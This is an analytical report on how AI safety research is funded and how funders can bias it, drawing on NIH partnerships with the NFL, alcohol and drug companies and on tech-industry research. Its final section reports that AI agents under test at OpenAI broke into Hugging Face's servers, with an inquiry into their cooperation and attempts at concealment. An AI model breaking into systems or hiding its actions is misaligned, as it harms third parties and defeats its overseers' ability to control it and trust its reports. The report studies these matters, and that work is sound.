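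Co-funded research can thus lead to adoption without a new law, but only if it sufficiently reduces the cost that prevents adoption. In this example, a project that halved the computing cost could succeed scientifically and still not lead to adoption.

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company facing a catastrophe that would bankrupt it has no financial reason to worry about how much worse the catastrophe could be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, with insurers enforcing minimum safeguards. An insurer that knew the true risk could offer a discount for safeguards, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one.

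Rivals' choices also matter. If every company adopted the safeguard, none would lose sales to faster competitors, and each would be $7 million a year better off than if none did. But any one of them could then gain $18 million by dropping the safeguard. It would save $15 million on computing and win $25 million in sales, but lose the $22 million benefit. A voluntary agreement would therefore be hard to keep without enforcement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) similarly argues that customers or the fear of regulation may give companies a profit motive for safety, but that fierce competition can distort the calculation.

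The hardest obstacle to adoption may be delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, but would take 69 months under a shared rule on how much computing they may use for research. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra risk.

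Without the contest for commercial leadership, a company in Gan's model would accept a month's delay if it lowered cumulative hazard, a running total of catastrophe risk, by 0.75 percentage points. The contest raises that threshold to about 8.3 points. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, so these numbers describe a scenario rather than how real companies behave. They suggest that a safeguard that delays an AI model would need to be far more effective to be adopted than one that only costs money.

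Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026. It includes safety controls and audits but no penalties, so in the example above *p* would stay close to zero, apart from any damage to a company's reputation. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed, though its audits could lower risk by improving safety work.

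Customers push for safety more reliably when they suffer the harm themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give bad legal advice. The businesses pay for the accidents, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The AI company benefits from its safety work only through the fees it can negotiate, so it may invest too little.

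In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the AI company out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules could reduce safety investment, which does not happen in Tsoy's. However, Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, whose victims may have no contract with the AI company or its customers.

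### Research that companies would fund anyway

Some safety techniques also make a product more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017, partly as safety research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the technique in ChatGPT, and its competitors voluntarily adopted similar methods.

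The technique did make OpenAI's model worse at some standard tests, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax". OpenAI reduced it by mixing in some of the original training data. Tsoy assumes that developers can manage this tax, so that more safety training never makes a model less useful. This assumption is reasonable for training from human feedback but not for a safeguard that slows every answer.

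A public grant for such work in 2023 would have added little, because companies were already paying for it. If a funder gives £1 million to a project and there is an 80 percent chance that a company would have done the same work just as soon, the grant adds £200,000 worth of research on average. But funders can't always tell which ideas will become profitable. In 2017 OpenAI was still a non-profit that relied on donations, so philanthropy helped pay for the early work on a technique that later seemed an obvious commercial investment.

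Companies are most likely to adopt the methods they would have developed anyway, and they may ignore those they wouldn't have paid for. Co-funding adds most when a company would use a result but not pay to produce it. Research that removed the slowdown in the example might qualify, because each company would gain from it but would prefer a rival to pay if the results were public. Drug companies co-fund precompetitive research for much the same reason.

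OpenAI gives a similar justification for its grant to the Alignment Project, saying that it invests heavily in its own alignment research and wants to support independent work and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier AI companies. The grant may well pay for research that OpenAI would not have done. Finding out whether public money has replaced company money elsewhere would require comparing the companies' own safety spending before and after the fund opened.

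### Venture capital for alignment

The Alignment Project also offered venture capital to for-profit applicants, betting that some alignment work could become a business, while universities and non-profits would get grants. The UK government argued at the launch that lack of trust was one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and that solving alignment would remove it. Geoff Ralston, whose Safe AI Fund is one of the backers, thinks safety and profit are compatible, but he accepts in *How profits can drive AI safety* that some challenges demand public investment.

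There is little sign so far that the offer led to any investment. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the first 60 awards mentions no venture investment. Its website still lists venture capital among the forms of support but doesn't name a company that received any. The investors may have made deals without announcing them.

Safety companies have raised large sums elsewhere. Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding what happens inside AI models, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The $150 million is about four times the Alignment Project's whole budget. Anthropic had invested in an earlier round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's platform helps customers improve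 their models' behaviour as well as monitor it, so customers have an ordinary commercial reason to pay.

Alice, an Israeli company that tries to break AI models before their release, raised $140 million in August 2026. Its clients include Anthropic, Google and Cohere (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'*). Other businesses use its simulated attacks to look for data leaks and breaches of their own rules. This shows that a market for safety services exists, but much of it concerns failures that would embarrass the buyer or cost the buyer money. This market is weaker evidence that anyone would buy a method for preventing a future model from escaping human control.

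### Purchase promises and prizes

A purchase promise could create the missing buyer, but proposals for AI safety are still early. A reader commenting on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* wrote that a group was thinking about such a commitment for AI safety "credits", but didn't explain what a credit would be. A donor would need that definition, because developers would otherwise not know what to build.

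Prizes have the same difficulty. In autumn 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spent about 16 hours on the case for a prize of tens of millions of dollars or more for solving an important alignment problem, and estimated the total cost at $10 million to $2 billion. If a $1 billion prize attracted 175,000 hours of work, which the researcher considered a middling success, the work would cost about $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize might attract nearly as much work.

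The main obstacle was finding a question worth the money. It had to be hard and important, but outsiders had to be able to work on it and show clearly that they had solved it. One idea at the time was to explain completely how a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition model, works. A judge could probably recognise success, but the winner's method might not work on a modern language model. With broader questions, a panel would have to rely on its own opinion to pick a winner, and entrants would not know what they had to achieve. The post suggested using only questions that nearly all alignment researchers accepted and that a strong sceptic had examined, and it leaned towards several smaller problems.

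A prize also pays for an invention whether or not anyone uses it. The pneumococcal donors avoided this by paying for each dose, and an AI safety funder could similarly pay for each month that a company runs a specified safeguard on its public models. In the example above, a little over $18 million a year would persuade the company, for a public gain of $250 million. The funder would need inspectors with access to the company's systems, and a company that had already decided to adopt the safeguard would have an incentive to hide this and collect the payments. Taxpayers might object to paying a company to reduce a danger that its own product creates, unless the money came from a compulsory fee on the industry.

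## Three NIH partnerships that went wrong over their donors

The drug companies in AMP wanted accurate results because a badly chosen target would cost them money in later trials, but some of NIH's other donors had reason to fear accurate results. In three partnerships between 2012 and 2018, NIH sought money from industries whose products or activities had contributed to the health problem being studied. The National Football League (NFL) offered money for research on brain injury, alcohol companies for a trial of moderate drinking, and drug companies for research on opioid addiction. The FNIH was involved in all three, and none went as planned.

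### The National Football League and brain injury

In September 2012 the FNIH announced that the NFL had pledged $30 million for research on "serious medical conditions prominent in athletes" that also affect other people. The league described the gift as unrestricted. Its agreements with NIH and the FNIH left the science to NIH, including the review of applications and the choice of grantees, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH* (2016). NIH policy also barred donors from peer review and from influencing grant decisions in any other way.

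At first it worked. NIH went ahead with four research plans over the next year. In 2013 it awarded $6 million of the league's money to Ann McKee of Boston University, who had criticised the league (6abc, *NFL health officials confronted NIH about researcher selection*).

In 2014 NIH proposed a further study, of people who had suffered repeated blows to the head. It would investigate chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative brain disease that doctors could diagnose only after death. NIH expected the study to cost about $17.5 million. The NFL would pay $16.3 million of that, more than half of its pledge. The league agreed in July.

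In May 2015, the best-ranked application came from Robert Stern, also of Boston University. Stern planned to follow hundreds of former professional and college players for seven years and hoped to find a way to diagnose CTE in living people, according to Sports Illustrated's *The NFL, the Grant Money, and the Business of Concussion Research* (2016). He had also filed a 61-page affidavit opposing the settlement of a lawsuit over concussions in the NFL.

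For three months, the league and members of its medical advisory body, the Head, Neck and Spine Committee, complained to NIH that Stern was biased and that conflicts of interest had tainted the review. One complaint was that a reviewer had worked with McKee. Walter Koroshetz, who directed the NIH institute in charge of the study, answered that the two had written an opinion article together, not research, and that NIH's rules allowed this. He also said that the league objected to Stern because of the affidavit.

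A donor may have good reason to report a conflict of interest, and NIH looked into the complaint before rejecting it. But the league's side had conflicts too. Richard Ellenbogen, a neurosurgeon who advised the NFL, had been a consultant on a losing application for the same grant. He first denied this and later called the role minor, according to 6abc's *NFL donations to brain research benefit league-linked doctors*. He also denied complaining about the selection and said he had left a call with NIH early to go to the operating room.

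In September 2015 NIH decided to go ahead with Stern and to pay for the whole study itself if necessary. The NFL did not pay. ESPN reported in December that the league had backed out because of Stern. A league spokesman, Brian McCarthy, told Fortune (2015) that the story was inaccurate, that NIH made all the funding decisions and that the league had no "veto power". The FNIH said the NFL had been willing to contribute.

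McCarthy was right that the agreement gave the league no veto. But the league had not yet handed over the $16.3 million, so it could still refuse to pay for a researcher it disliked. NIH had to use public money it could otherwise have spent on other research.

The ESPN report led Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee to investigate. They collected documents and held briefings with NIH, the FNIH and the league, and published six findings in May 2016. Four were against the NFL:

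- The league had improperly tried to influence the selection of the grantee.
- Members of its Head, Neck and Spine Committee had played an inappropriate part in that attempt.
- The league had no basis for its argument that Stern's study was not the long-term study it had asked for.
- The league had broken its commitment to respect the science and put health and safety first.

The staff also found that the FNIH had failed as an intermediary between the league and NIH, and that NIH's leaders had protected the integrity of the review.

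The NFL rejected the allegations. The investigators worked for the House minority party at the time, so their report carries less weight than one from the full committee would. Their criticism of the FNIH still deserves attention, because the league was able to spend three months lobbying NIH about a grant. The staff recommended clearer rules on how donors may communicate with NIH.

### The trial of moderate drinking

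The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) trial came out of a real scientific dispute. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* (Oppenheimer and Bayer, 2019) traces the dispute back to 1974. Many studies had found less heart disease in moderate drinkers than in heavy drinkers or abstainers. On a graph of deaths against drinking, this gives a J-shaped curve. In 1988 the British physician Gerald Shaper and colleagues objected that many abstainers are former drinkers, who tend to be older and in worse health. A 2006 review of 54 studies found the J-curve only in those that had misclassified former or occasional drinkers. The seven studies without this error showed no significant difference in mortality between drinkers and long-term abstainers.

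A randomised trial could avoid the problem, because it would assign people at random to drink or abstain. NIH's National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA) wanted such a trial but was unlikely to find enough money for it.

In June 2013 NIAAA staff wrote a "business" proposal to get the money from the alcohol industry. NIAAA would control the design, the choice of lead researcher, the analysis and the publications, much as NIH was supposed to control the NFL study. The staff also suggested crediting the funding to NIH grants, without naming the companies behind it. They pointed out that the industry would benefit because, once the results were public, companies could use them to support "whatever arguments and claims they choose" (quoted in Rabin, *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking*).

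The same year, two university researchers approached Diageo, one of the world's largest spirits producers. Other companies joined the discussions through an industry-sponsored group, the International Center for Alcohol Policies. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) analyses the emails that NIH later released, from June 2013 to February 2015, and lists 14 subjects that the companies raised. These included the number of participants, whether to count breast cancer as an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate negative results. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile.

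The researchers and NIAAA staff tried to reassure the companies. In a conference call in December 2014, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish "less desirable" results. Kenneth Mukamal of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, who later led the trial, said yes, but added that the trial would not enroll people at high risk of breast cancer. Two months later, before the trial had enrolled anyone, Mukamal and NIAAA staff edited an email to an industry group to promise that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

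NIH policy bans staff from soliciting gifts, and some staff knew they were close to doing so. According to Carome (2018), in *Outrage of the Month*, one wrote that presenting the plan to industry directly could count as solicitation, "which we absolutely cannot do". Another warned a colleague that a senior official coming to a meeting knew nothing about the possible source of the money, and said they should keep it that way.

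The FNIH, which was responsible for raising such money, received the proposal only in 2015. The proposal did not mention the earlier meetings with the industry, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*. NIAAA then prepared a public call for applications. While staff were writing it, two or three researchers who later led the trial advised them extensively on its content, according to NIH (2018). NIAAA chose Mukamal in 2016.

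Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard provided most of the money. The FNIH had raised $67.7 million from private donors by June 2018, and NIAAA expected to add $20 million over ten years. Press reports usually gave the total cost as $100 million. The public register of clinical trials listed only NIAAA as the sponsor.

### What the trial could and could not have found

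The researchers planned to enroll 7,800 people aged 50 or over with an above-average risk of heart disease. Half would have one drink a day and half would have none. After about six years, they would compare the two groups' rates of cardiovascular disease and diabetes. The main measure left out heart failure, which alcohol can cause.

The trial was also too small to settle whether a daily drink raises the risk of breast cancer. For a rough estimate, suppose that half the participants were women and that 0.35 percent of the women who didn't drink developed breast cancer each year, a plausible figure for their age. Over six years, the 1,950 or so women in the non-drinking group would have about 41 cases. If a daily drink raised the risk by 10 percent, the drinkers would have about 45. Chance alone would often produce a difference of nine cases between groups of this size, so the researchers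 could not have distinguished a real increase of four from chance.

The trial's planners told grant reviewers in 2016 that the study was "not powered to identify negative health effects", meaning it had too few participants to detect them reliably. Some peer reviewers warned that industry input could bias the findings. A senior NIAAA official advised Mukamal's team to ignore those comments.

The alcohol industry could have gained even from a trial that found no benefit. If drinkers and abstainers had the same rate of heart disease, and the trial was too small to show an increase in cancer, companies could have presented the result as evidence that moderate drinking is safe.

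### How the drinking trial ended

Roni Caryn Rabin of the New York Times first reported on the industry's funding in July 2017. Mukamal told the Times that the researchers had "literally no contact with anyone in the alcohol industry" while planning the study. In March 2018 the Times reported, based on emails and travel vouchers obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, how NIAAA officials and scientists had courted the companies. Collins, NIH's director, then ordered two reviews.

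The trial began enrolling people in February 2018 and had 105 participants when NIH suspended enrollment on 10 May. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its $15 million commitment in early June (Williams, *Anheuser-Busch Won’t Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study*). On 15 June NIH announced that it would end the trial. By then NIAAA had spent $4 million and the FNIH $11.8 million of the donors' money, together about $150,000 per participant.

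A working group of Collins's advisory committee concluded that NIAAA's early contact with the industry made the planning look biased, and that NIAAA staff had in effect steered the grant to Mukamal. Two outside experts reviewed the science for the group and thought the trial should not have gone ahead as designed. The group warned that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". NIH's management office found that a small number of NIAAA employees had broken the rules on soliciting gifts and fair competition. They did so before the FNIH became involved, and the FNIH itself acted properly, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018).

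Mukamal defended the trial in a statement that Healio's *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (2018) prints in full. He said that the sponsors had no input into the trial's design and had not contacted its staff about it since it began. He added that three external scientific panels and ten ethics boards had approved the protocol. He argued that no trial can answer every question, and that this one had enough participants to study heart disease, diabetes and deaths from any cause. The researchers would also record heart failure and cancer, and they had excluded the people at highest risk to protect them.

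Some of this defence is convincing. Ethics boards would probably object to a trial that told women at high risk of breast cancer to drink every day. Counting deaths from any cause would capture fatal harms that the main measure missed, although six years is a short time for slow-growing cancers. The claim about the sponsors is much weaker. Even if the companies stayed away once the trial began, they had already spent more than a year discussing its design with Mukamal and NIAAA.

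Mitchell and colleagues argue that the companies did not need to dictate the protocol to bias the trial. NIAAA officials thought the trial was very unlikely to happen without industry money, so they and the researchers had to persuade companies that the design suited their commercial interests. In that sense, officials, researchers and executives produced the bias together. Oppenheimer and Bayer are more sympathetic to NIAAA, whose scientists had concluded that only a randomised trial could end the dispute. The accounts are compatible, because the more important NIAAA thought the trial was, the more reason it had to accommodate the companies that could pay for it.

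The pursuit of donors may also have affected other research. Williams reports evidence in *NIH Turned Down Investigators Who Provoked Ire From Alcohol Industry* that NIAAA may have rejected an unrelated application to please possible sponsors. The evidence includes an email exchange in which NIAAA's director assured an alcohol executive that the institute would not fund a type of study linked to alcohol advertising. The working group noticed that NIAAA had reduced funding for some research relevant to alcohol policy, but concluded that such changes were not unusual.

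NIH was also investigating itself. Collins chose the working group's members and made his own deputy, Lawrence Tabak, its chair. Carome, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, called for the inspector general of NIH's parent department to investigate. NIH's control of the inquiry is a fair reason to doubt the finding that only a few employees were at fault, though NIH did publish the emails that embarrassed it.

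The scientific question remained open, and in 2019 Oppenheimer and Bayer saw no prospect of another trial. Researchers at the University of Navarra in Spain have since begun one with public money from the European Research Council. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* (Martínez-González, Barbería-Latasa and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which compares giving up alcohol with drinking moderately. It had more than 7,500 participants by November 2025, according to *The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease*. All of them drank when they joined, so the trial will not show whether abstainers would benefit from starting.

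### The opioid partnership

In May 2017 NIH announced a partnership with industry to respond to the opioid epidemic. One goal was to halve the time needed to develop non-addictive painkillers. FDAnews' *White House Opioid Commission Announces Research Partnership* reports that leaders of more than a dozen drug companies agreed to work together and to use NIH as a clearing house for their research. The plan was to spend about $400 million, and Collins hoped industry would pay half.

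Drug companies had relevant expertise, and their trade association counted more than 40 non-opioid pain compounds that its members were developing. But some companies had also made and marketed the opioids. KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Were Set To Team Up With NIH On Massive Opioid Study* (2018) reports that in one week of April 2018, Kentucky sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing and Miami sued several manufacturers and distributors, including Purdue Pharma and Teva.

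NIH's advisory committee had already recommended that NIH take no money for this work from companies "involved in litigation of concern" related to the crisis, and give them no part in governing it. The fitness company CrossFit, a critic of NIH on this issue, published the wording. Collins did not fully accept the advice, replying in BioCentury's *Collins responds to criticism of HEAL Initiative* that the crisis was too large for any one organisation or sector and that drug companies should contribute.

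NIH launched the research programme, HEAL (Helping to End Addiction Long-term), on 4 April 2018. About two weeks later it announced that it would decline cash from drug companies and pay for the research itself. Collins later explained that the FNIH's board and others saw a "reputational risk" in taking the industry's money to develop alternatives to opioids, given the industry's part in the crisis. According to Evans, in *HEAL*, NIH would instead ask companies for promising compounds, devices and data that they could share openly.

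NIH could afford to refuse industry's money because Congress had just added $500 million a year to its budget for research on opioids and pain (NIH, 2026). One year of that funding was more than twice what industry would have contributed in total.

Industry kept a role without paying. NIH set up a committee on which experts in drug and device development could share data and discuss possible treatments. Drug Store News reported that the drug industry's trade association had joined the committee and was to tell its members about the programme and suggest scientific advisers. Companies could still influence the research by choosing which compounds to offer. Scientists in the programme have since assembled a library of nearly 3,000 small molecules for about 60 possible targets in pain and addiction, according to NIH's *HEAL Accomplishments Summary 2025* (2026).

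Nobody showed that a drug company had tried to influence HEAL's research, and a partnership with strict rules might have worked. But people who had lost relatives to opioids might reasonably have distrusted a study the manufacturers paid for, even if its methods were sound. The decision also came a month after the revelations about the drinking trial. Collins contrasted the two cases when he told Congress about the alcohol money in May, according to the advocacy group Alcohol Justice.

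### Comparing the failures

The problems arose at different stages of funding, so the same firewall could not have prevented them all.

| Partnership | What failed | When the problem arose | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | Selection of the grantee | After NIH had ranked the applications | Went ahead with public money |
| Moderate drinking | Design of the question | About two years before the FNIH was involved | Stopped after 105 people had enrolled |
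| Opioids | Legitimacy of the source | Before NIH accepted any money | Went ahead with public money |

The written firewall worked in the NFL study in that NIH funded the researcher its reviewers had ranked first. Its only failure was that it didn't stop the NFL from withholding its money. A donor that can still withhold payment has some power over an agency's decision even without a formal say in it, because officials know they may lose the money if the donor dislikes their choice. Koroshetz and his colleagues accepted that loss, but a poorer agency might have picked the second-best application.

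In the drinking trial, a rule against donors reviewing applications would have changed little. By the time anyone applied, the companies had already discussed the trial's outcomes, participants and size with the people who would run it. An honest panel could have chosen the best application and still funded a question that suited the donors.

No firewall could solve the problem with the opioid money, because people objected to the donors themselves. Refusing the cash met that objection, but it left taxpayers to pay for research on a problem that some of the companies had helped to cause. Arguably, those companies should have paid through a tax or a court settlement that gave them no say in the research.

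Congressional staff criticised the FNIH's handling of the NFL, NIH's reviewers cleared it over the drinking trial, and the foundation's own board raised concerns about the opioid money. An intermediary seems to protect research best when it is involved before anyone makes promises to a donor.

These cases can't show how often such partnerships fail. The FNIH had raised about $1 billion from companies and other donors since 1996, and most of its projects never caused a scandal. But journalists exposed the NFL's objections and the courting of alcohol companies, and without the emails the drinking trial would have looked properly run to outsiders. There may be similar cases that nobody has found.

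The outcome depended most on whether NIH could pay for the work without the donors. It could replace the NFL's $16.3 million and do without the drug companies' $200 million or so, but NIAAA believed it could not run the drinking trial without the alcohol industry. In the Alignment Project, the British government could probably replace OpenAI's £5.6 million if the company withdrew, but it could not buy access to a company's unreleased models if that company refused.

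## How AI companies can influence research they help to fund

AI safety researchers often study the products and conduct of the companies that help pay them. A company may fund an evaluation that its own model could fail, or a study that could support a law against something it does. It can influence such research without anyone falsifying a result, either with money, as alcohol companies influenced the plans for the drinking trial, or by deciding who gets access to its models, data and staff.

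### Sponsored studies in medicine

In 2017 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, gives each difference as a risk ratio, the rate in company-sponsored studies divided by the rate in the others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
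|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independent studies of a drug favoured it, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of the sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Evidence on harms matters most for a comparison with AI safety, but the reviewers found only four usable papers, and the confidence interval is so wide that sponsors could have a large influence or none.

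The usual signs of a badly run study don't explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up as soundly as other studies did, and they were more often properly blinded. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports other possible causes listed by the reviewers, including the framing of the question, the choice of design, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Spin would fit the finding that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their results.

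Bias may not explain all of the difference. Companies tend to pay for large trials when earlier results are promising, so the drugs they test may actually be better. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive", which is a stronger claim than the reviewers' own quality ratings support.

The review also concerns companies that sponsored, and in many cases ran, studies of their own products. A donor to a co-funded programme probably has less influence, because a public agency or a panel shares the decisions. A similar count would be hard to do for AI safety, because researchers would first have to agree on which results favour a company.

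### Industrial selection

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways technology companies can influence what scientists learn about the companies' products. Most of its examples come from social media, especially Meta, so applying them to AI safety relies partly on analogy.

One way is selective funding, which can lead to industrial selection even when every researcher is honest. In the standard case, manufacturers of drugs for irregular heartbeats funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and some of those scientists became leaders of their field. Many of these scientists had measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. A large publicly funded trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

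This can happen without misconduct. Suppose an AI model has a harmful tendency, and two groups of honest researchers look for it. Group A's method detects it in 80 percent of studies and group B's in 30 percent. With equal funding, the groups publish equally often, and 55 percent of all studies report the tendency.

A company then starts funding the field but gives money only to group B, perhaps because it sincerely thinks group B's method is more rigorous. Public funders still divide their money equally. If the company provides a share *c* of all the money, group A gets (1 − *c*)/2 and group B gets (1 + *c*)/2. The share of studies reporting the harm is then 0.8 × (1 − *c*)/2 + 0.3 × (1 + *c*)/2, which simplifies to 0.55 − 0.25*c*.

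| Company's share of the money | Group A's share | Group B's share | Studies that report the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

A regulator who acted only if most studies reported the harm would act in the first case but not in the others, even though every researcher reported every result truthfully.

A company that provides a fifth of the money, which is about OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project, would at first shift the proportion of studies reporting the harm by only five percentage points. (Nobody has shown that OpenAI favours one method in this way.) But the shift grows if public funders give more to the larger group because it has more staff and more papers. Suppose that after the first round they divide their money in proportion to what each group received in the previous round, while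 the company keeps providing a fifth of the total. Group A's share then falls by a fifth every round. After five rounds it is 16 percent, and only 38 percent of studies report the harm. That is a slightly larger shift than a donor with 60 percent of the money would cause in one round.

The calculation assumes that the harm is real and that readers count studies without asking how sensitive each method is, as a careful reviewer would. If group A's method often raised false alarms, moving money to group B might improve the field. But in a real dispute, nobody knows at the time which method is right, so checking individual studies for errors would not reveal the bias.

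### Publication, design and distraction

A company can also publish the results it likes and withhold the rest. Its own scientists usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

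*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. This is one critic's account, given after he had left, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

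Co-funding offers some protection against companies blocking publication, since a university team with a public grant normally doesn't need a donor's permission to publish. But the team plans its work using what companies have already published. If a company tries five safeguards and reports only the one that worked, outsiders may overestimate how well safeguards generally work and waste a grant repeating one of the failures.

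Researchers designing a study have many defensible choices, and a company can prefer the ones that suit it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards of proof in different studies of Meta's platforms. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real effect.) In a joint study with academics of the 2020 US election, people who left the platform were 2.6 percent less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After correcting for the many comparisons they had made, the researchers got a p-value of 0.076 and treated the result as not significant. Such a correction is good practice, but the objection is that researchers applied a stricter standard when looking for possible harms than when looking for benefits.

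The election study also shows that academics may not know the conditions of their own experiment. The study's academics had registered their plans in advance, but during the study period Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the journal's reviewers did not know about. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. An AI company could similarly give outside testers a version of a model with more safeguards than the version its own staff use.

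Companies can also influence which questions researchers ask. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors in September 2026. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are common in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. But assessors who keep to a company's list of areas may never examine the subjects it left out.

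Companies can also pay for research that is sound and important but draws attention away from their products. Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. An AI company could fund work on criminals who misuse its models but none on its own decisions about training and release. But a critic could make this accusation about almost any choice of topic, and would need evidence about what the company declined to fund to support it.

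Readers can allow for such influence only if they know about it. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its grants or fellowships, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The comparison is crude, since one person may write several papers or none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues blame the field's lax habits more than concealment. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors of a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy had company affiliations that it didn't disclose. The article now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for a big technology company or received its money. A funder that excluded everyone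 with such ties might struggle to fill a review panel.

### Access as leverage

Once a medicine is on sale, a university can buy and test it without asking the manufacturer. Outsiders can test a public AI model as ordinary users, but the company usually keeps the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), its training data and all its internal versions private. Some developers publish their models' weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish those of their most capable models.

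Drug companies also control things such as compounds still in development and the records of their own trials. But a medicines regulator can demand those records before it lets a company sell the drug, whereas a safety researcher who wants an AI company's records generally has to ask for them.

Tests on the finished model can't replace such access. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't affect the argument about timing.

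Social media research shows how a company can use its control of data. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected from it or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data. They had written several papers before it emerged that the data lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that Meta had omitted them deliberately. In the election study, Meta had to approve every experiment, and the observer overseeing the project called the arrangement "independence by permission".

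### The METR inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself.) OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail:

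| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Team | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation |
| Time on the premises | Six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models |
| Questions included | The agents' actions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment |
| Questions excluded | How the behaviour arose in training, how well safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies |
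| Data | About 1,300 records of agents' work and a large collection of their messages, but no use of the main model involved and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms |

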